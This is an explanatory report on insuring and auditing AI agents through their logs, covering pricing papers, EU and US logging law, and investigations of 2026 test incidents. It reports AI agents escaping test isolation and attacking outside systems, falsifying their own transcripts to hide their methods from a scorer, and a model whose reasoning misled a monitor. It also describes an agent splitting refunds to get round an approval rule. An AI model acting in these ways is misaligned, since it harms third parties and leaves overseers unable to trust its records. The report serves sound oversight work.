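Logs are especially weak evidence about rare, expensive losses. Suppose the retailer loses $400,000 to mistaken refunds in a single weekend once every 20 years on average. This adds $20,000 to the expected annual loss, doubling it, but a year's log has a 95% chance of containing no such weekend. Ten years of logs would still have a 61% chance of containing none.

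Insurers have priced rare events with little data before. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, and a later study found this was roughly right. A government report from the same period estimated once in 20,000. The insurers' engineers inspected the plants, which suggests that an insurer might learn more from examining the retailer's permission rules than from counting its past refunds.

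### What insurers want to monitor

Trout and colleagues expect monitoring to develop in two stages. In the first, auditors would examine each client's controls every year and repeat the technical tests about every quarter. Clients would have time to fix any problems, and those that didn't would pay more or lose their cover. This would be slow and expensive, but insurers would learn which controls reduce losses.

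Later, model providers and cloud hosts would supply much of the evidence directly. The paper's list of useful telemetry includes:

- the model version, and whether the provider's content filters are on
- the number of calls, and how often the provider's safeguards block one
- which tools the agent uses, in what order, and how often it takes high-impact actions such as payments
- whether human approval steps occur as designed
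- the structure of the system prompts and the general topics of the agent's output.

Data on the topics an agent discusses could help an insurer without revealing any conversation. If the retailer's agent began giving financial advice, the insurer would learn that it was covering a risk it hadn't priced. But a model provider usually can't tell whether a refund went through.

The paper's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which Fortune (2025) describes as building insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. The company would benefit if insurers required the audits that the paper recommends. The paper notes that its other authors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

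### Does monitoring reduce losses?

Trout and colleagues base their case for monitoring partly on cyber insurance. They compare the loss ratios (the share of premiums spent on claims) of the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups. The quartile with the lowest ratios averaged 29% below the market. The gap between the best and worst quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged. They conclude that careful selection of clients, required security controls and advice to policyholders all help.

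These figures don't show that monitoring works. Because the paper ranks insurers by their loss ratios, the top quarter would look good even if every insurer were equally skilled. If the results of 20 identical insurers varied randomly with a standard deviation of 22 points, the best five would beat the worst five by about 53 points. The same insurers finishing on top year after year would be stronger evidence, but the averages can't show whether that happened.

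Better insurers may also choose safer clients. Or they may charge more, which lowers claims as a share of premiums. For example, $600,000 of claims is 60% of $1 million in premiums but 40% of $1.5 million. Trout and colleagues argue that pricing alone can't explain such large differences, but they can't separate the effect of choosing safer clients from the effect of preventing losses. They also cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured firms and by 250% across the economy. The survey has the same problem, because careful firms may be more likely to buy insurance. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers make their clients more secure.

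An insurer could test whether monitoring reduces claims by offering it to a random half of its new clients. It would need about 3,200 clients in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the yearly claim rate from 10% to 8%. A young market for agent insurance may not have that many clients for years.

Cyber insurers also use "outside-in" scans, which examine an applicant's systems from the internet within minutes. Trout and colleagues credit these scans with making cover for smaller businesses cheaper to sell. With a scan, the insurer doesn't have to rely on a questionnaire, which applicants often answer incorrectly. But a scan can be fast and cheap without predicting claims, and it can't reveal the retailer's refund limit or whether employees read what they approve.

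The paper also uses telematics, the devices that record how a vehicle is driven, to explain how insurers could charge by use. It doesn't present telematics as evidence that monitoring prevents crashes. Monitored drivers might have fewer crashes because careful drivers volunteer for monitoring, because monitored drivers brake more gently, or both. With an agent, the company that runs it would have to make most of the changes in behavior. The retailer might lower its refund limit to get a discount. Agent usage is also harder to interpret than mileage, because a tool call may be an order lookup or a $2,000 payment, while a mile of driving carries a similar risk from one year to the next.

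### Scoring each action

Xu and colleagues try to solve that problem with a method they call trace-economic underwriting, which estimates a loss from the log of each task (the trace). A program gives every action five scores: how irreversible it is (α), how much it could affect (β), how uncertain the agent was (γ), when it happened (δ), and how clearly the evidence would link a loss to the agent (ε). It combines them as follows:

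risk of an action = α × (w₁σ(β) + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε)

The weights w₁ to w₄ depend on the type of work, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Irreversibility (α) multiplies everything else, so an action that only reads data, which has an α of 0, always has zero risk. By default, an external email has an α of 0.80 and a completed payment has an α of 0.90. A $20 refund therefore has the same α as a $2,000 one, and the calculation has to account for the difference in size elsewhere.

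In the paper's worked example, a coding agent takes ten actions to repair some software and update a production database. The repair scores 0.081, the database update scores 0.621 and the rest score zero, for an average of 0.070. The method then calculates a risk for the whole task, R, and a probability of failure, *p*:

R = 0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 ≈ 0.290

*p* = σ(6R − 3) ≈ 22%

With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is about $6,450. Adding charges for administration and extreme outcomes brings the premium to $12,324, which few companies would pay to insure a single ten-step task. The score might be more useful for deciding whether to pause the agent before the database update. The paper suggests pausing when *p* exceeds 15%.

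The result depends on how the second term of R is calculated. Here it uses the single riskiest action, but elsewhere the paper averages the riskiest fifth, which in this case means two actions. Averaging those two would reduce *p* to about 13%, and the agent would go ahead without a pause.

Xu and colleagues tested the score on 5,000 real runs by coding agents. They measured its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The score's AUC was 0.637, lower than the 0.676 for a neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls and the 0.658 for a simple model based on which tools the agent used.

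The score therefore ranked more than a third of the pairs wrongly and did slightly worse than a much cruder method. Xu and colleagues accept the lower accuracy because an insurer can explain the score to a customer or a claims adjuster. However, the test measured task failure rather than financial loss. An agent can fail to fix a bug without causing any loss, or delete a customer's data while fixing it.

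### When researchers write the loss labels

The paper's most impressive result comes from 25,000 simulated tasks whose traces were designed to contain most of the information needed to set the correct price, so it doesn't show that real traces contain that information. The simulation gave each task a hidden probability of failure, then generated the trace's risk scores from that probability with a little random noise. The correct price was the same probability multiplied by an average loss. Pricing from the trace gave an average error of $569 per task, compared with $17,700 when every customer was charged the same price.

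The method also priced each task from its own trace, which is complete only when the task ends. This could work for a metered premium that the retailer pays in arrears, but to set a fixed premium in advance, an insurer would have to predict next year's traces from last year's.

The researchers also used 1,000 real coding runs, but these had no insurance claims attached. They assigned each run to one of four invented customer types, with average assets from $2,000 to $250,000, and calculated losses using their own rules, with 31 public incidents as a guide. They then simulated intervening, for instance with a human review, whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost. This led to interventions in 18.8% of all runs and cut the average loss in the worst 5% by 72%, to about $3,100. A simple list of dangerous tools triggered interventions in 25.7% of runs and left that average loss at about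 $5,000.

The 72% depends on assumptions about the size of the losses and how much of each loss an intervention prevents. If human reviewers caught only 13.6% of dangerous actions, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the benefit would be much smaller.

An expert reviewed 300 of the labels and left 295 unchanged, but saw the suggested labels first. The expert rated the reasoning behind the loss as fully sound in only 53.7% of cases and partly sound in the rest. An expert can easily confirm that deleting a database is riskier than reading one, but not know whether the deletion would cost $5,000 or $50,000.

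Results like these can show what follows from a set of assumptions. An insurer could substitute its own loss values and check whether the same actions still deserved a review. Xu and colleagues present the results as evidence for comparing policies, not as final insurance rates. Testing whether high scores come before expensive losses would require real claims.

### Why a narrow role is easier to price

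Traces can improve a price only if they distinguish clients who would otherwise pay the same. Suppose half of an insurer's clients have expected claims of $10,000 a year and the other half $30,000. A flat price of $20,000 is $10,000 too high for the first group and $10,000 too low for the second. It may also drive away the safer clients and leave the insurer with the riskier ones. If the traces show which group a client belongs to, the insurer can avoid both problems.

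Xu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this advantage outweighs estimation errors once the insurer has enough comparable tasks. The number of tasks needed grows in proportion to the number of features in the trace, which is at most the features per step times the maximum number of steps. A support agent with 10 features per step and 20 steps has at most 200. A general-purpose agent with 100 features per step and 1,000 steps could have 100,000, so the insurer might need 500 times as many tasks. Doubling the largest possible claim, with everything else unchanged, multiplies the number of tasks needed by 16.

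For this reason, the paper limits its method to agents with a defined role, meaning a fixed type of task and restricted permissions. The theorem guarantees success with enough data but doesn't guarantee failure with less, so it doesn't rule out pricing a general-purpose agent. Xu and colleagues accept that software could compress a complicated trace into fewer features. They argue more convincingly that without a defined role, the customer can't tell which activities the premium covers, and an adjuster can't check why a task fell into a particular risk class.

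The retailer's agent suits this approach because it has few tools and handles 100,000 similar cases a quarter. But its insurer couldn't reuse a formula fitted to coding agents. Taking few actions can be a bad sign in customer service, so agents with higher scores might even be less likely to fail.

### Few claims, changing models and shared failures

The theorem also assumes that every task comes from the same stable process and that losses are independent, but neither assumption is reliable for agents. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, while claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices. By then, agents could be handling tasks eight times as long as those in the data.

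The paper proposes that insurers pool their incident data, including tool call logs, to learn faster. Malpractice insurers did something similar for anaesthesia, and deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, although the shared data was only one of the causes. Insurers in new markets usually prefer to keep such data to themselves.

Shared failures are harder to deal with, because more data doesn't remove them. Three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one faulty update could affect thousands of policyholders. Suppose such an update has a 2% chance of happening each year and would raise the average claim from $10,000 to $200,000. The expected claim is then $13,800 per client. Xu and colleagues give a formula for the variance that remains however many clients the insurer has:

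variance = *q*(1 − *q*) × (difference in average claim)²

With *q* = 0.02 and a difference of $190,000, the standard deviation is about $26,600 per client, nearly twice the expected claim. Selling more policies doesn't reduce the standard deviation, and neither does a better log of each client's agent. In the simulations by Xu and colleagues, accurate prices alone didn't keep the insurer solvent. A large extra charge for extreme losses raised the solvency rate from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover.

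Many companies keep a second provider's model as a backup, which reduces the damage from an outage but not from a model that keeps working and approves the wrong refunds. Insurers currently manage the risk by setting low coverage limits, in the tens of millions of dollars, and excluding large failures at model providers.

### Settling a claim

To enforce an exclusion like that, an adjuster has to work out whether the model or the retailer's own software caused a loss. Trout and colleagues suggest rerunning the prompts on the model without the harness, checking any documents the agent retrieved, and looking for instructions in the system prompt that pushed the model towards the mistake. The adjuster can rerun the prompts only if the retailer kept their full text, not just hashes.

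Even then, the answer may be unclear. A model can respond differently to the same prompt, and the provider may have withdrawn the version involved. If the model requests the wrong refund in 30 out of 100 reruns, the adjuster still has to decide whether the retailer's permission rule should have blocked it. The paper predicts that few claims will be large enough to justify this work, but argues that the records should be available for those that are.

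Logs can also determine how many losses there were. Suppose the $400,000 lost that weekend went out in 1,200 refunds of about $333 each, and the retailer pays the first $1,000 of every loss. If each refund counts as a separate loss, the insurer pays nothing, but if they all count as one, it pays $399,000. A log that traces every refund to the same faulty rule would support the retailer's case for a single loss. Trout and colleagues recommend that policies state in advance when several errors count as one.

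### What policies require in 2026

Insurers are revising their cyber policies as AI agents take on more tasks. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report, names MSIG, QBE and Beazley among those reviewing their wording. The risks became clearer when agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped from tests and attacked other companies, although the attacks caused no reported damage. Most insurers were clarifying how existing terms apply to AI, and QBE said it would still cover a conventional cyber incident that began with an AI-related event.

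Cases are harder when an agent uses access its owner gave it. Most cyber policies require a security event, such as a break-in, but the retailer's agent could pay $400,000 in mistaken refunds with valid credentials and no intruder. An accurate log might then weaken the retailer's claim by showing that nobody broke in. In the same Claims Journal article, some executives said parts of the industry were discussing exclusions for costly decisions by agents that work as designed, and for failures of one model that affect many companies.

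Elsewhere in the market, AI exclusions are spreading faster. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes insurers preparing to exclude AI risk. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in the US. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it, though her company sells underwriters the evidence to price AI risk.

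The reports differ partly because they cover different kinds of insurance. The Reuters report in Claims Journal was about cyber policies, while the standard exclusions introduced in January 2026 apply to general liability policies, which cover harm to other people. Trout and colleagues quote the standard definition of generative AI, which includes any trained system that can create "content or responses". That definition would probably include the retailer's support agent.

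There is no clear public example yet of a policy that requires agent logs or bases its premium on them. Trout and colleagues recommend both, and the insurance broker Lockton warns in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) that autonomous transactions could lead to different underwriting and pricing. Startups may be the first to do either. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), Harbor wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad calls and cover the remaining risk with its own money. It would have to inspect tool calls to block them, so it could also use data from those calls to set prices. Coverager's *Klaimee raises $5.5 million* describes another startup that scores agents before insuring them, but those scores could come from tests instead of logs.

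An insurer could more easily start by requiring the retailer to keep its tool call logs for two years and produce them after a loss, since this doesn't depend on predicting anything. The policy would have to state how much of the log may be missing. Otherwise, an hour-long storage fault could leave the retailer without cover for a $400,000 loss.

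## What must be logged and reported by law, and what have logs shown after real incidents?

If the retailer's insurer doesn't require it to keep its agent's logs, the law might not either. The EU's main logging rules cover only high-risk uses of AI, which probably don't include a support agent that makes refunds, and they don't apply until December 2027. US state laws on advanced AI bind the companies that develop the models, not the retailers that use them.

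### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. Under Annex I, AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

Suppose the retailer buys an agent that screens job applicants. Under the Act, the software company that developed the agent is its provider, and the retailer is its deployer. If the retailer had built the agent itself, it would be both.

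Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, the AI Act's record-keeping rule, providers must build high-risk systems that can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after selling it, and help the deployer monitor its operation.

As the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen explains, the provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control. Article 19 contains the provider's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's, which is to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. If six months is long enough for a hiring agent, the retailer could in mid-July delete the log of a rejection made on 10 January 2028, and an applicant who sued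 in September would find no log.

Deployers must also report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, signed in July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, mainly because the supporting standards and national authorities weren't ready. It didn't change the logging rules themselves.

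The regulation also exempts high-risk systems already in use by those dates until their design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model reached the EU market. The retailer could therefore buy a hiring agent in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027, and the logging duties still wouldn't apply if its design hadn't changed significantly. Few AI products go that long without changes, but someone would have to decide whether a new model version counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

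Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, written before the postponement, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, that is €60 million. The amending regulation caps the fine at the lower of the two figures for companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized, so one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined at most €3 million.

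### What the Act leaves open

Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The provider of a hiring agent must work out from the Act's general purposes whether to log an applicant's score, the reasons for it, or the reviewer's name.

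Article 12 doesn't specify who must write the log either, so the agent's own harness can write all of it. It also doesn't require hashes, outside checkpoints or a comparison with a second record. A company could therefore comply with the article and still be unable to show that its log is complete. Zhao similarly points out that the article doesn't establish which records would settle a given claim.

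Article 12 also requires only that the system be able to log. But the provider can require more in its instructions, which deployers must follow. If the provider instructs the retailer to keep full logging on, switching it off would breach the Act.

The phrase "under their control" could also cause disputes. If the hiring agent sends its logs to a separate monitoring company, the provider and the retailer may each argue that the other controls the logs. Their contract should settle this before the agent screens anyone.

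### Who can demand the logs

Article 21, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to give the authorities access to logs under its control if they make a reasoned request. Article 26 has no equivalent rule for deployers, but requires them to cooperate with the authorities.

The European Commission's *Article 74* also gives the national bodies that enforce the Act full access to a provider's documentation and to the data used to train and test a high-risk system. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and the other evidence has proved insufficient.

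The amending regulation gives stronger powers to the AI Office, an EU body that supervises most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, as well as AI on very large online platforms. The Office can order a company to retain any data needed to assess compliance, though this can't recover logs the company has already deleted. It can also inspect the company's premises, copy its records and question its staff. A company that refuses an inspection can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses, which is €50,000 a day for a company with an annual turnover of €365 million.

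Insurers, private auditors and business customers still have to obtain logs through a contract or a court, because these articles give them no access and confidentiality rules restrict what the authorities can pass on.

### Standards and drafts

Technical standards could supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standards project on logging for AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. According to Zhao, standards bodies were still drafting their guidance on logging in September 2026. If the EU publishes a reference to a finished European standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow the standard will be legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act.

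The IETF's drafts create no legal duties. One of them, known as AIMS, is a working-group draft, so an IETF group has agreed to develop it but may still change it. Its seven minimum audit fields omit an action's arguments. According to Zhao, AIMS also requires tamper-evident audit records and more authorization than a click in an agent's chat window. It leaves each company to write its own policy and decide what counts as compliance.

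The other two drafts are individual submissions, which anyone can post without the IETF's endorsement. The audit architecture by Kuehlewind and Birkholz proposes four types of record, which for the coffee machine refund might contain:

| Record type | Example |
|---|---|
| Interaction | The shopper's complaint and the employee's approval |
| Action | The $340 refund as the payment company received it |
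| Delegation | The retailer's decision to let the agent make refunds on its behalf |
| Authorization transition | The issue of the grant, and later its expiry |

The last type would let an auditor reconstruct what the agent had permission to do at any moment. The design calls for an auditing service separate from the agent but lets one company perform several roles. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this creates a risk of collusion, and suggest an independent recorder or registration in a transparency log as a remedy.

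*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed format for recording a whole session, including messages, tool calls, results and any visible reasoning. Its first goal is to assure readers that the recorded conversation is the one that took place, which a signature alone can't do. This version lists an expiry date of 29 August 2026.

The same draft compares logging rules from eleven laws and standards. It says that all of them require some protection against tampering, but it quotes no AI Act provision on this point. It also cites Article 19 instead of Article 21 for the authorities' right to see logs. Companies should therefore check its summaries against the original texts.

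PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, may matter more to the refund agent than the AI Act does. It requires companies to keep audit logs for 12 months, with three months immediately available. Guidance from the industry body that publishes the standard recommends logging enough, where possible, to audit an AI system's prompts and reasoning. PCI DSS binds companies through contracts, and whether it covers the agent would depend on the agent's access to card data. Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping agent records for at least 12 months, twice the AI Act's minimum.

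### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must also publish frameworks, but they have 72 hours to report an incident, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million.

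The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

None of these duties requires keeping runtime logs, although a developer could hardly explain an incident within 72 hours without any. An insurer could learn from the audits about the safety practices of the company that supplies the retailer's model, but not whether the retailer's employees approved its refunds.

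### OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack

Some of the most detailed evidence of what agent logs can show comes from tests by AI companies in 2026. The agents were attempting hacking exercises, not working for customers, and many of their usual safeguards were off. Annex III doesn't list hacking exercises, so Article 12 probably wouldn't have required logs of them even if it had been in force.

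In July 2026, OpenAI ran tests in which each agent was supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI hadn't authorized. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI held the records. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and unedited reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

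The investigators depended on OpenAI for a complete set of records. After the first visit, they had questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and they noted in their second report that the data was incomplete. OpenAI then provided a broader set of transcripts. That set still lacked a small part of the relevant activity, and METR couldn't explain why many agents' runs ended at about the same time on 12 July.

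OpenAI also chose the dates that METR could examine. METR didn't investigate earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR says it noted in the report any other removal that was important to its conclusions. It admits that some of its drafting decisions reflected a concern that companies might stop inviting outside investigators, but it stands by its findings.

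METR used the records to reconstruct when agents joined the board, what they sent and how they divided the work. One agent coordinated much of that work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received assignments that originated with that agent, though the sample is small and the true share could be from about 17% to 48%.

It is less certain why the agents acted this way. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and much less to steal answers. This conclusion depends partly on the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully explain their actions.

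METR also found that agents had falsified some of their own transcripts. The agents wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had reached their answers, so they looked for ways to hide their methods. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one that ran. METR saw only small-scale falsification.

The Replit agent invented business data, while OpenAI's agents falsified the log itself. A separately written record of which programs ran could expose such falsification if the agents couldn't alter that record.

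The real share of falsified transcripts may be higher than 7%. The transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them, and METR describes those agents as often unreliable.

### What Anthropic found in its own transcripts

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed its own records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into another organization's systems. The company Irregular had built the test environment. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

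The search missed a fourth incident. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set of runs that also had internet access, including one from January in which a model had attacked a real target. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about seven months before anyone noticed it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

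This is much better evidence than the first search, but finding four known incidents is a weak test of a scan. A scan that caught only 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). Anthropic also designed the scan after it knew about the four, so it could be worse at finding other kinds of incidents.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite strong evidence against it. It admitted it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

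In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful code to a public software repository, and fifteen outside systems installed it. To study the model's behavior, Anthropic restarted it from points in the original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also measured the model's internal activity and found what it calls weak evidence that the model's statements sometimes differed from its internal state.

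Reruns also changed how Anthropic interpreted a second case, in which the log looked reassuring because an internal research model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the run, it usually continued the attack.

Anthropic could do these reruns because it had the full transcripts and the models themselves, which an insurer's adjuster often wouldn't.

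The models' reasoning could also mislead automated reviewers. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads an agent's reasoning afterward. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. The same kind of monitor caught the other incidents. An auditor who uses AI to read logs should therefore also have it assess the agent's actions without seeing the agent's explanations.

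Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, which came to light when the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions during the institute's own tests. In that case, the model had internet access by design.

Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. These terms are broader than those METR had at OpenAI, but in both cases METR needed the company's consent. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work.

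## How can companies game the evidence, and what deters them?

Suppose the insurer offers the retailer a discount if its agent makes fewer than 1,000 permission escalations a quarter, instead of the current 4,300. The retailer could earn the discount by reducing the risk, for example by correcting the product descriptions that lead to expensive returns. It could also earn the discount without reducing the risk, by raising the agent's limit from $200 to $5,000 so that the agent hardly ever has to ask for approval, or by deleting escalations from the log.

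A company seeking a discount could improve its product descriptions, raise the agent's payout limit or delete log entries. Only better product descriptions would make a claim less likely. Raising the limit distorts the measurement, because the agent could now pay out $5,000 by mistake, yet every log entry would be true and hash chains, witnesses and second writers would not reveal a problem. Deleting entries is false reporting, which those protections can often expose. A certificate or a fine creates the same temptations as a discount. The general problem is known as Goodhart's law: a measure tends to become less informative once it is a target.

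### The retailer's options

An insurer can easily spot a higher limit if it receives the agent's permission settings for every date in the period. Less obviously, a company could leave the limit at $200 and have a manager approve one grant in July that covers any refund to any shopper until the end of September. Every refund above $200 would still have an approved grant. The insurer can expose this by checking what each grant covers, but it would still have to judge how broad a grant should be, since approving forty refunds for the same faulty coffee machine in one batch may be sensible.

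A rule that requires a grant for refunds above $200 also encourages splitting them. The agent could refund the $340 coffee machine in two payments of $170, neither of which needs a grant. It might do this without any instruction from the retailer, because a blocked agent usually looks for another way to complete its task. An auditor can look for split refunds by adding up the payments for each order, shopper and card over 30 days. This check also flags shoppers who returned two $170 kettles, so someone has to review the results. It misses refunds that the retailer paid half to the card and half in store credit, because the payment company sees only the card payment.

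The retailer could also log large refunds as "price adjustments" and leave them out of its report on refunds. An auditor who matches every payment to a log entry, whatever its label, would find them. Labels for incidents are harder to check, because someone has to judge whether a shopper's message was a complaint about a wrong refund or just a question. An outsider can relabel a random sample and compare the results, but the sample can't include incidents that nobody recorded.

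If the insurer rewards a high refusal rate, the retailer can raise the rate by adding easy cases. Suppose the agent refuses 400 of 500 dangerous requests, or 80%. The retailer could send it another 9,500 that any model would refuse, and report a rate of 99%. The retailer could also increase the number of refusals by making its filter so strict that it blocks harmless requests.

Zhao gives a similar example from a test of tools that look for agents with more permissions than they need. A rule that flagged every agent scored 0.601 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.654 scored by rules based on security guidance. The remedy is for an outsider to choose the dangerous requests and the retailer to report how many harmless requests its agent refused. The agent could still fail against an attack the outsider didn't think of.

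A low number of rollbacks may also please an insurer, and the easiest way to keep the number low is to leave mistakes uncorrected. Staff could instead correct wrong addresses by hand, so that no rollback appears in the log. An auditor can compare the log with shoppers' complaints, replacement deliveries and changes between nightly backups. This won't reveal mistakes that no shopper noticed, or changes that someone made and reversed between two backups.

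The retailer could send its riskiest cases to a second agent whose actions aren't in the log. The payment company's list would show any card refunds this agent made, and the model provider's bills might show an undisclosed account. Neither record would help if the second agent used a different model provider and gave refunds as store credit. The auditor could still compare the number of cases shoppers opened with the number in the log, unless the retailer also kept the second agent's cases in a separate system.

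Even an accurate report can mislead if the retailer chooses the dates after seeing the results. If unapproved large refunds occur at random, about once a month on average, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one month in a year will have none. The insurer should fix the period in advance and include the busy weeks after Christmas. A retailer that knows the dates may be careful only during that period, so the insurer also needs unannounced checks at other times.

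### How large must a penalty be?

Suppose misreporting would save the retailer $200,000, through lower premiums and a certificate that attracts new customers, and that an auditor would detect it 5% of the time. If the retailer cares only about expected costs, it will report honestly when

0.05 × penalty > $200,000, so penalty > $4 million.

The penalty includes everything the retailer would lose if an auditor caught it, such as fines, contracts and the $200,000 itself. If the auditor caught misreporting 20% of the time, a penalty just over $1 million would be enough to deter it, and at 50% the penalty would need to be just over $400,000.

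Raising the chance of detection is usually better than raising the penalty. A company that can pay at most $1 million before going bankrupt has no more reason to fear a $4 million penalty than a $1 million one. Large penalties also make an auditor's mistakes more expensive. If audits wrongly accused 1% of honest companies, a $4 million penalty would cost honest companies an average of $40,000 each.

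Refusing to pay a claim may be too weak a penalty. If the only penalty were losing a $400,000 claim, misreporting would still be worthwhile for the retailer unless the chance of losing that claim was above 50%. The insurer would examine the log much more closely after a large loss, but this does little to deter a retailer that doesn't expect one.

The calculation also treats the company as a single decision-maker. A manager who earns a bonus for a low incident count may have left by the time an auditor finds the missing incidents. Many people report honestly without working out whether they would benefit, so the calculation applies best to companies that are willing to cheat.

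### When should silence count against a company?

Before it sells a policy, an insurer faces adverse selection, in which charging everyone the same price drives away safer customers and attracts riskier ones. Trout and colleagues give the example of two voice agents that offer financial advice and look alike from outside, although only one has good output filters and human oversight.

Xu and colleagues simulated a market where every customer paid the same price. Low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and left, and the price rose toward the cost of covering the riskiest customers, who used agents for financial operations. The customers and losses were invented, so the simulation illustrates the process but doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real market.

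Moral hazard arises after the sale, when insurance makes a customer less careful. The retailer's employees approve about 16,000 large refunds a year. If each approval takes three minutes and staff time costs $25 an hour, approvals cost about $20,000 a year. A retailer whose insurer pays for most mistaken refunds might raise the agent's limit to save that money. The insurer can discourage this by making the retailer pay part of each loss and requiring notice of any change to the limit.

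Logs could help with both problems, but only if companies share them. Suppose three retailers have expected yearly claims of $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the insurer, which can't tell them apart, charges each $20,000. The safest retailer can show its log and pay $10,000. The other two would then be charged their average, $25,000, so the middle one also gains by showing its log. The insurer can then conclude that the retailer that hasn't shown its log is the riskiest, and charge it $30,000.

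This reasoning fails if disclosure is expensive. If preparing the log for an outsider cost $12,000, the safest retailer would pay $22,000 in total, more than the original price, so it would stay silent too. The reasoning also fails if the insurer doesn't know whether the retailer has the evidence, because a new company may have no log to show. Silence should therefore count against a company when it has the record, or had a duty to keep it, and could share it cheaply without exposing customers. Even then, silence can justify a higher price or a refusal to certify the claim, but it doesn't prove that a particular refund lacked approval.

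### What happened in other industries

Workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work, has a similar problem. Under experience rating, an employer pays a higher premium if its past claims cost more than those of similar employers. The employer can lower its premium by making work safer or by discouraging injured workers from filing claims.

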